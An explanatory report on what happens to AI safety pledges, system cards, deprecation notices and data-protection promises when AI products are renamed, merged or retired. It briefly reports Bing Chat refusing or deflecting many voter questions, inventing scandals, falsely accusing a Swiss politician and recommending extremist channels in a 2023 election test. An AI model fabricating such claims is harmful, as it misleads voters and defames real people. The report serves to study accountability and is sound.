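# What happens to safety commitments when AI products are renamed, merged or retired

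## What a safety commitment is attached to

A safety commitment is a promise or a legal duty about how an artificial intelligence (AI) company tests, releases, monitors or withdraws its models and products. For example, a company may promise to test before release whether a new model could help with biological weapons, to publish the results, or to warn customers before it switches an old model off. Each commitment applies to something specific, such as a company, a product or one version of a model. AI companies often rename products, put new models behind old names, merge with other companies and withdraw models, in some cases within months. The commitment may then pass to the successor, lapse, or stay in force for a model that nobody can use any more.

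What happens to a safety commitment depends largely on what it originally covered. This is easy to miss because everyday names like "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" sound like single objects, but each refers to several layers that can change separately.

### From the company to the answer on the screen

A *product* is a branded service that people use. A *model* is the trained network, a set of numerical weights, that produces the product's output. One product may run on different models over time. The *provider* is the legal entity, such as OpenAI or Google, that develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

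Businesses that build software on a model reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes a name for the model. The name may identify a *snapshot*, a fixed version whose identifier often includes a date, as in `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. OpenAI offers snapshots so that developers can lock in one version and keep its behaviour consistent. The name may instead be an *alias*, a stable name that the provider can point at a different snapshot.

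OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` keeps its name when the model behind it changes. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes the alias as a pointer to the newest "Instant" model in ChatGPT and warns that the underlying snapshot will change regularly. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists changes on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. The definition of the alias also changed. In June it meant the latest Instant model, in August the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October the latest one available to business customers as well. OpenAI lists no dated snapshot under this alias, so developers who use it cannot stay on a particular version. The software developer Willison (2025) called a similar earlier alias, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, risky to build on because it tended to change without warning.

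The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to fixed weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to the newest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to a single snapshot with fixed weights.

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. The provider surrounds the model with a system prompt (standing instructions added to each conversation), filters that look for dangerous requests, and a router that decides which model receives a request. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a given identifier stay the same, but warns that changes to the router, the filters or the sampling logic, which picks each word from the model's probabilities, occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Some differences are larger. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault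 in image encoding that had degraded the performance of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models kept their names, but OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

A provider can also make two products out of one model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both have the same weights, but Mythos 5 runs without some of the safeguards. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies in Fable's place when filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy Fable's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic tells the user when this happens. In those sessions, fewer than 5% of the total, Fable 5 customers were reading the output of a different model with different test results. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude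 Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes the pair as one underlying model.

The layers are easier to tell apart in an invented example. A company called Alder runs a chat assistant called Finch. In January it publishes a *system card*, a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards (Google and some others call it a model card). The card covers the snapshot and the filter in use that month. Each later row of the table changes one thing, shown in bold.

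| Month | Legal entity | Product name | Alias | Snapshot | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Alder | Finch | finch-latest | finch-0110 | version 1 |
| March | Alder | Finch | finch-latest | finch-0110 | **version 2** |
| May | Alder | Finch | finch-latest | **finch-0502** | version 2 |
| July | Alder | **Wren** | finch-latest | finch-0502 | version 2 |
| September | Alder | Wren | **wren-latest** | finch-0502 | version 2 |
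| November | **Birch** | Wren | wren-latest | finch-0502 | version 2 |

For two months the card accurately describes the service. In March the results that depended on the filter go out of date, although the weights have not changed. In May Alder points the alias at new weights, so the card now describes a model that the assistant no longer runs on, but users still see the same name on their screens. The new product name in July and the new alias in September do not change the assistant's behaviour, but anyone who searches for safety tests of "Wren" will find none under that name. In November the software stays the same, but the company that made the promises no longer runs it.

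### Kinds of commitment

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no statute requires a company to make. It usually attaches to the company that signed it, and sometimes covers only models above a certain capability. No authority can enforce it just because a company made it. In the United States, however, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, can act against companies whose public statements deceive customers, which gives some promises indirect legal force.

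A *safety framework* is a company's own policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It attaches to the company and to levels of capability, so a model is still covered under a new product name. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes testing under the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company therefore kept Fable 5's biological safeguards in place for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also tied a rule on customer data to capability. It keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models with similar or higher capability for 30 days.

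Wording like this still applies when a product gets a new name or version. Its weakness is that the company wrote the rule, can rewrite it, and decides whether a later model is "similar". Outsiders can compel the company to follow its framework only where a statute, an order or a contract gives them that power.

A system card is attached to something much narrower, a snapshot of a model and the safeguards around it at the time of testing. One card may cover two products, as Anthropic's does for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as two configurations of one model. A card is mostly a record of findings, so it contains little that anyone could enforce, though a regulator might act on a false statement. A more common problem is that the card goes out of date. When a company updates a model or derives a new one from it, it may issue an *addendum*, a short supplement to the earlier card,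 instead of a full new card. Readers then have to judge which of the older results still hold.

A *contract term* attaches to a service and to the parties who agreed to it, and the customer can enforce it. Its scope may be narrow. For example, Google's deprecation policy for Gemini products in Google Cloud is part of the cloud terms of service and applies only to listed features and services. Promises on a documentation page have a less certain status, because they bind a company in contract only if the customer's agreement incorporates the page, and the company can edit the page.

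OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. In a version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* with entries up to July 2026, the three-month period did not cover image models. OpenAI later added them, and on 10 November 2026 it gave three months' notice for `gpt-image-2`. It also gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not image models, without stating why the six-month rule did not apply. The policy has an exception for safety and compliance concerns, but OpenAI does not invoke it for those two models.

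A *regulator's order* attaches to a legal entity and its conduct, and often extends to that entity's successors, so a product's name has little effect on it. The agency that issued the order can ask a court for penalties.

A *statutory duty* attaches to a role, such as provider of a model above a certain size, and binds whoever fills it. The authority named in the statute enforces the duty. Which duties apply to an altered model depends largely on whether it is legally still the same model or has undergone a *substantial modification*, a change large enough to trigger new duties. Each law sets its own test for this, and the European Union's AI Act has the most elaborate one.

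### Four events

A *renaming* changes the product name or the alias but not the company or the weights. Duties that bind the company continue. Whether a promise that mentions only the old product still applies depends on how it is interpreted, and the published tests become harder to find.

The reverse happens when a company replaces the model but keeps the name, and this is easier to miss. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells ChatGPT users that their earlier conversations and the background they have shared can carry over to a newer model, though tone and style may differ. This continuity is useful to them, but it also makes the replacement harder to notice. Some replacements are *silent updates*, which leave no public trace tied to a version and a date, and these are the hardest for an auditor to follow.

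A *change of owner* does not always change the legal entity. If a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company still exists and keeps its contracts and any orders against it. A buyer who acquires only the model and the brand is a different entity, and takes on the obligations it accepts or the law imposes.

*Retirement* is the point at which customers can no longer use a model through a given service. *Deprecation* is the earlier announcement that this will happen, usually with a date and a recommended replacement. A model can be retired from one service and remain available on another. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but left it in the API, where the last general-purpose snapshots will close eleven months later. Some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's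 dates apply only to platforms it operates, and partner-operated services such as Amazon Bedrock set their own. Retirement also does not mean deletion. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

The table gives some current dates for the providers' own APIs. The dates for Gemini 4 Argon come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements.

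| Model | Snapshot or release date | Announcement | End of service | Requests after that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sept 2025 | 30 Sept 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | fail |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | fail |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
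| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and it gave exactly 60 days' notice for Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks, and Google recorded in a single log entry that it had deprecated the model and rerouted its traffic.

The last column matters more for safety than the dates do. When a request fails, the customer has to choose another model and so notices that the old one is gone. When Google reroutes the request instead, the old name becomes an alias for a different model. The customer's software still requests `gemini-3.7-flash` but receives responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash. On its cloud platform, however, Google permanently deactivates retired models, and a request for one typically returns an error.

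After any of these events, a customer needs to know who owes what, about which model, and who can check. After 15 December, Google will remain the provider, and Gemini 4 Carbon will handle requests even if the customer's software still sends the name Gemini 4 Argon. Google's notice, as Releasebot reproduces it, covers prices, token use and response times. A customer who chose Argon for its safety results will have to look up Carbon's separately. To confirm which weights produced a given answer, an outsider would need a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from a published evaluation to the model now in service.

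## The White House and Seoul pledges: promises tied to named models and companies

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to governments. The companies have since replaced the models they were selling in 2023, and some have changed themselves.

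### Five models and no companies

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text of the commitments. It names five models but no companies, referring instead to "companies making this commitment". A separate announcement names the signatories.

Where a commitment mentions particular models, a scope clause limits it to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Some of the eight commitments mention no models, so the clause does not limit them.

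| Commitment | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming), with inside and outside experts | major public releases of new models in scope |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | the company |
| Protect model weights from theft | unreleased weights of models in scope |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | systems in scope, or the company's existing bug bounty programme |
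| Mark AI-generated audio and images | publicly available systems in scope |
| Publish reports on capabilities, limits and safety tests | significant public releases of new models in scope |
| Research societal risks | the company |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | the company |

The duties to test and report therefore arise when a company releases a new model. The text does not require companies to repeat a test after a filter changes, correct an outdated report, or do anything in particular when a model retires. It also sets no deadline for the report, so Google missed no date in the text when it published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out. The security commitment covers "unreleased" weights, but does not specify whether these include the never-published weights of a retired model whose output the company once sold.

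The watermark or attached data should identify "the service or model" that created the content, though not the user. This would help an outsider trace the content to its source, but a company can comply by giving only a product name, which may not help much if several models have run under that name.

### Whether the scope clause still works

Companies have withdrawn most of the named models from at least part of their original service. Google closed its PaLM API in August 2024. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 but kept it in the API longer. Anthropic retired Claude 2 in July 2025, and OpenAI scheduled the end of DALL-E 2 for May 2026. Titan is harder to date because Amazon used the name for a whole family of models. Amazon had a newer family, Nova, by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues looked mainly at Nova when they scored the company.

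These retirements don't cancel the clause, because the names are only examples. The word "current" is a harder problem. If it refers to July 2023, the clause sets a fixed floor, and almost every leading model released since is above it. Commentary from that month fits this interpretation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments did not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine likewise concluded in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that they would apply only to the next generation of models.

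If "current" refers instead to the day of each release, the clause covers a model only when it is more powerful than every other model on the market. A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would never release a covered model. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, is far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023, so it is covered if the threshold is fixed at the 2023 level. If the threshold moves with the market, the clause excludes it because more powerful models were available that month, and also excludes most of the smaller and cheaper models that companies sell.

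The White House changed the clause when the second group signed in September 2023. According to Wang and colleagues, the new version covers a model only if it is more powerful overall than the best one its own developer has made so far, rather than the industry's best. That makes sense for companies that never led the industry, but coverage then depends on who owns the model. In the hypothetical case of Alder and Birch, say their best models score 60 and 90 on some agreed test. If Alder's next model scores 75, it beats Alder's own best, so the commitments cover it. If Birch buys Alder and releases the same model as its own, the commitments don't cover it, because 75 is below Birch's best.

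Neither version explains how to measure "overall more powerful". This hardly matters for today's flagship models, which are far more powerful than GPT-4, but it would for a small model close to the threshold. An outsider can no longer run Claude 2 through Anthropic's API for comparison and would have to rely on scores from 2023. On balance, the July clause is still usable, but only as a fixed minimum.

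The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into ...". The text sets no end date and leaves open whose regulations count and who decides whether they cover the same issues. A company could argue that the EU's AI Act or an American state law has already released it from part of the pledge, and nothing in the text would clearly refute that. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but as Wang and colleagues note, this did not undo the companies' commitments.

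### How the signatories scored

Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues did part of this auditing and accountability work as outsiders.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, such as "internal red-teaming" or "report safety evaluations". They gave each company one point or none on each indicator, for a total of 480 decisions. Two of them scored all 480 independently and agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only documents the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

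The table shows each company's total score and its scores on the two commitments most directly related to evaluations. It uses the study's indicator-level results, in which the totals for Palantir and Scale AI are slightly higher than in the study's text.

| Company | Signed | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 100% | 71% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
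| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 67% | 86% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 33% | 71% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| IBM | Sept 2023 | 53% | 0% | 86% |
| Nvidia | Sept 2023 | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| Salesforce | Sept 2023 | 50% | 0% | 57% |
| Palantir | Sept 2023 | 47% | 0% | 43% |
| Cohere | Sept 2023 | 43% | 33% | 71% |
| Scale AI | Sept 2023 | 40% | 33% | 43% |
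| Adobe | Sept 2023 | 37% | 0% | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% | 43% |
| Stability AI | Sept 2023 | 37% | 33% | 57% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% | 14% |

The average score was 53%. A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a pledge, which does not necessarily mean the company broke it. The companies had promised public reporting but had never agreed to publish proof that they kept their other pledges, and they have good reasons to keep some security details private. Apple had also signed only five months earlier. The scores are better read as a measure of how much of each pledge an outsider could confirm.

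Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, 92%, partly because companies with no audio or image models received the points automatically. Protection of model weights had the lowest, which the study gives as 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes from Palantir. The introduction lists it among the eleven companies with no points, but the detailed table gives it all three points.

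A company's promise can be checked only against particular models, and those models get replaced, so the researchers scored each company on its flagship at the end of 2024. The evidence did not always concern that model. Claude 3.5 had only an addendum, so Anthropic earned its points for reporting the model's limitations and intended uses from the Claude 3 model card. Amazon earned its point for internal red-teaming from a statement about its AI systems that mentioned Titan, but lost the point on insider threats because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova. A stricter rule about which model the evidence must describe would have lowered some scores. Companies also often withdraw documents from their websites, so old evidence disappears.

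Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as fulfilment, and suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing. They single out a page where Anthropic lists each voluntary commitment next to the steps it has taken. Such a page is also useful after a renaming, if the company maintains it.

### Seoul, and a signatory with a new name

The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 name companies but no models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is the official record. Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

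The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. The text defines frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This threshold also moves as models improve, but it includes models that only match the most advanced ones, which the White House clause excludes.

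The Seoul commitments work well with new model names because their central duty is to have a framework and follow it. Their legal status is no stronger than that of the White House text. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies them in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* as a private-sector proposal that no authority has enacted.

A list of companies can also go out of date when a signatory changes its name. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, began to call itself Z.ai in mid-2025. Its commitments still apply, but they include no procedure for reporting a change of name. The only revision logged on the UK government's page is the addition of further organisations on 7 February 2025, before the change. A reader looking for Z.ai among the signatories therefore has to know its former name, and should search under both names to check whether it has published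 the promised framework.

### Inflection, a signatory without most of its staff

Inflection AI is a harder case than Zhipu because its name stayed the same. The company, which made the chatbot Pi, was among the first seven signatories at the White House. In March 2024, two of its three founders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft under a deal that also licensed Inflection's models to Microsoft. Microsoft did not buy the company, and the legal entity that had made the promises still existed, but most of the people who were supposed to carry them out had left.

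Nothing in the White House text transfers a commitment along with staff or a licence, so Inflection and Microsoft each remained responsible only for their own pledges. Microsoft had signed on the same day as Inflection in July 2023, so its pledge covered whatever the former Inflection team built there. If the team had joined a company that never signed, no White House pledge would have covered the team's next model.

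The commitments are harder to apply to the models Inflection had already built. If a licensee holds a copy of the weights, the text does not specify which company must protect them or which must report on a new version. The commitments about models also lost much of their practical effect for Inflection. The July clause's testing and reporting commitments apply only to models beyond the industry frontier, and a company that has just lost most of its researchers is unlikely to release one.

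Inflection did not disown its promises after the departures, and two months later, in May 2024, it signed the Seoul commitments in its own name. Digital Watch's *Leading tech companies commit to responsible development of AI* (2024) lists it and Microsoft as separate signatories. There is less evidence that Inflection acted on its promises. According to Wang and colleagues, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies that summer what they had done about the White House commitments, and every company except Inflection replied.

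The researchers' own search found enough public evidence to give Inflection 11 of the 30 points. The company had published material on its models' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. The researchers did not find sufficient evidence of red-teaming or protection for model weights, and they found no published safety evaluations. Four of the 11 points were for watermarking, where companies without audio or image models received points automatically.

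Inflection and Google were the only companies to receive credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Inflection's credit also needs caution because the search went back to the start of 2023. A description written before March 2024 could have earned the credit even if the people described had since gone to Microsoft.

### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes from the document at length, gives it a different title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

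The Accord binds companies. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

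These duties aren't limited to a named model, so they continue when a company replaces or renames one. The drawback is that the auditor examines the company's controls in general. An auditor could find that the controls work without establishing whether a given published evaluation describes the model customers are using.

Webindia123's detailed account of the Accord includes no clause on successors and no reference to the 2023 commitments. The 2023 commitments are to last until regulation replaces them, but a new statute would not end the Accord's pledge, because the companies commit to the measures "regardless of whether this is required of companies". They also accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law.

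Enforcement is as weak as before. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote him praising the companies' "self-policing". The original text had no penalties and no timetable, as Stan (2026) notes in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

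| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | say publicly which technical safeguards it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | *try* to convene the independent board committee |

An outsider can check most of these more easily than "advancing AI safety research", one of the 2023 promises. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the audit itself has no deadline. The December list also includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which had become part of SpaceX.

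Only five of the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments have signed the Accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed. Microsoft, which took in most of Inflection's staff, therefore has no duty under the Accord to hire an auditor, and its 2023 commitments are unchanged.

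## Bing Chat becomes Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft has also made promises about individual products. In July 2023, the month it signed the White House commitments, it introduced a chatbot for businesses called Bing Chat Enterprise and promised not to save what employees typed into it. Microsoft kept that promise when it renamed the product in November 2023, but dropped the promise in September 2024 without changing the product's name.

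European law covered Bing Chat, the consumer version, as part of the Bing search engine. In October 2024, Microsoft launched Copilot as a separate service, which raises the question of whether the same legal duties still apply.

### Three promises about workplace chats

Microsoft offered Bing Chat Enterprise at no extra cost to organisations with certain Microsoft 365 licences. Its main attraction was "commercial data protection", under which Microsoft promised that it would not save chats, that nobody at the company could view them, and that it would not use them to train models (Microsoft, 2023). Miller (2024) wrote in *Copilot Branding for Bing Tweaked Yet Again* that these guarantees were the key difference between the free and commercial versions, and that few other features differed.

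On 15 November 2023, Bing Chat and Bing Chat Enterprise both became Copilot. Microsoft repeated all three promises in its announcement, but they no longer came with a distinct product name and now applied to people who signed in with a work account and whose employer had an eligible licence. People who used a personal account got a product with the same name but without the protection.

Customers found this confusing. One asked on Microsoft's forum for the official names, to use them correctly in company materials. Eric_VanAelstyn (2023), a Microsoft employee, replied in the thread *Copilot is the new name for Bing Chat Enterprise!* that both chatbots were now "just Copilot" and that eligible work users got effectively the same protection as before. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate paid product that can search a company's files and emails, became Copilot for Microsoft 365 at the same time.

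Microsoft kept the old product name in part of the licence. Administrators switched the data protection on or off through a "service plan", a component of the licence with a display name and an internal part name. In *Copilot (formerly Bing Chat Enterprise) service plan name change* (2023), Microsoft told administrators that the display name would change in January 2024 from "Copilot" to "Commercial data protection for Microsoft Copilot". The part name remained `Bing_Chat_Enterprise`, so administrators could trace the protection back to the original product, although the name did not show the terms of that protection.

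### Chats become records

On 15 August 2024, Microsoft announced changes to Copilot that it said would enhance security, privacy and compliance (Seth_Patton, 2024). It said enterprise data protection would replace commercial data protection, which would "no longer apply". Microsoft (2024) told administrators to expect the change between mid-September and mid-October.

Foley (2024) wrote in *Microsoft's Copilot with Data Protection to get prompt retention and more* that the most notable change was that Microsoft would start to retain prompts and responses. Foley's publication asked Microsoft how the two kinds of protection differed but had received no reply when the article appeared. A Microsoft representative had given a fuller answer in a comment under the company's announcement.

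The table compares what Microsoft promised at each stage.

| | Bing Chat Enterprise, July 2023 | Copilot, November 2023 | Copilot, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the protection | commercial | commercial | **enterprise** |
| Are chats saved? | no | no | **yes** |
| Are chats used to train models? | no | no | no |
| Does the Data Protection Addendum cover all chats? | not promised | not promised | **yes** |
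| Can the employer audit chats and search them for legal cases? | no, as none are saved | no, as none are saved | **yes** |
| Is the chat free of advertising? | not promised | not promised | **yes** |

The Data Protection Addendum is the part of Microsoft's business contracts that governs how the company handles customers' data. Because it is contractual, it binds Microsoft more firmly than a promise in a blog post.

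The promise that nobody at Microsoft could view chats also changed. Microsoft's *Enterprise data protection* does not repeat it. Instead, the company promises to use customers' data only as they instruct, and covers chats under the same contractual terms as customers' emails and stored files.

The change helped customers that needed records, such as banks that have to keep their employees' communications and could not do so with a chatbot that saved nothing. But companies that wanted no record lost the strongest protection available, because nobody can steal an unsaved chat or demand it in a lawsuit. Employees also lost some privacy from their employer. Customers could not tell any of this from the new name, and "enterprise" sounds at least as protective as "commercial".

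### The workplace terms in 2026

Microsoft later renamed the workplace product Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, then Microsoft Copilot Chat. On its current support page, Microsoft says the latest renaming did not change data protection. It still promises not to train its foundation models on users' chats. It logs prompts, responses and the web searches they trigger, and the employer's administrators can view the logs.

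According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, which uses the longer product name, Microsoft stores each prompt and response in Exchange, its email system, and uploaded files in the employee's OneDrive folder. Employers can apply retention policies to the chats. Microsoft acts as a data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf.

Bing is no longer in the product's name, but Copilot Chat still sends it queries to search the web, and the Data Protection Addendum does not cover them. When Copilot Chat needs information from the web, it sends Bing a few words based on the prompt. In one of Microsoft's examples, an employee mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam and asks for a financial summary. Bing receives the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", without the name of the employee or the employer. Microsoft handles these queries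 under its general services agreement and privacy statement, as an independent controller responsible for its own compliance with the law. They also fall outside its commitment to process European customers' data within the EU.

### An election test of Bing Chat

The consumer chatbot's reliability became a public issue in 2023, when the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested it on elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. Their *Generative AI and elections* (2023) describes the tests. The chatbot combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with Microsoft's search technology.

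The researchers worked with political scientists and journalists to write questions that voters might ask, such as who was standing, what the polls showed and how to vote. They wrote 3,515 prompts but could run only 867 because Bing's checks for automated visitors kept interrupting them. They opened a new browser for each prompt, connected through Swiss or German internet addresses and left the chatbot on its default "Balanced" setting. They collected 5,759 answers between 21 August and 2 October.

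Thirteen people then classified 1,374 of the answers by hand. They put any answer with a factual error in the error category. They labeled an error-free answer "evasive" if the chatbot refused, changed the subject, challenged the question or warned that the information might be incomplete. The remaining answers counted as accurate.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
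| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

The errors included wrong election dates, retired politicians presented as candidates and invented scandals. In one answer the chatbot falsely accused a Swiss member of parliament of taking money from a lobbying group to support the legalisation of cannabis products. It also attributed false polling figures to news outlets that had published the correct ones.

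These percentages apply to questions the researchers chose, which were not a random sample of what voters ask. The accuracy figure is also strict, because a correct answer with a warning counted as evasive. But 31% is a high error rate for basic facts that were already available online.

The chatbot's answers to the same question also varied. The researchers asked 13 times in German which candidates were running in Hesse. The chatbot named outdated candidates on 21 August, gave the right ones on 24 August and was wrong again a week later. Overall, it answered correctly about a fifth of the time. One correct answer after an update is therefore weak evidence that the provider has fixed a problem.

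### Microsoft's corrections and the tests that followed

AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft its first findings and six of the prompts in early October 2023, shortly before the German elections. Microsoft replied that it had made significant improvements and corrected some of the answers. It also recommended the more restricted "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but left "Balanced" as the default.

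After the elections, the researchers manually ran the six prompts again at least twice each, along with 14 prompts that Microsoft had not seen. Answers about polls and about a scandal involving the Bavarian politician Hubert Aiwanger had improved. The chatbot had previously recommended extremist channels on the messaging service Telegram, but now it refused to recommend any. It still mixed up Swiss candidates and their cantons, and in two of three attempts it invented a story when the researchers asked about corruption allegations against a politician. The sample was small, but the results suggest that Microsoft corrected particular answers without solving the general problem.

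One of the published answers from this check dates from 13 November, two days before Bing Chat became Copilot. The full study appeared in December with the old name in its title, and the researchers mentioned the change at the start. A later research paper based on the same data, *A Dataset to Assess Microsoft Copilot Answers*, uses the new name, even though the collection ended six weeks before the renaming. A search under only one of the names finds only part of the evidence, and a careless reader could mistake one test for two.

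AlgorithmWatch tested the chatbot again under its new name. From 29 July to 12 August 2024, it and CASM Technology questioned Copilot, Google's Gemini and two versions of ChatGPT about elections in three other German states. Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, reports that they used 512 prompts and analysed 107,021 answers. Safeguards had improved since 2023 in every system except GPT-3.5, the older ChatGPT version, but AlgorithmWatch still judged the chatbots unreliable. Microsoft responded that Copilot relied on highly ranked search results and that the company was monitoring the elections to improve its systems.

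Marsh gives no separate error rate for Copilot, and the second test used different questions and categories. The results therefore can't show how much Copilot had improved on the 31% error rate of 2023. Both tests also took place before Microsoft relaunched Copilot as a separate consumer service in October 2024.

### The European Commission's requests

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them. The Commission designated Bing as a "very large online search engine" in April 2023. Microsoft must therefore assess the risks Bing poses, including risks to elections, and take measures to reduce them.

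On 14 March 2024 the Commission asked Bing and seven other designated services how they managed the risks of generative AI. Pinsent Masons' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny* (2024) lists the others as Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. All eight services had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April to answer the rest.

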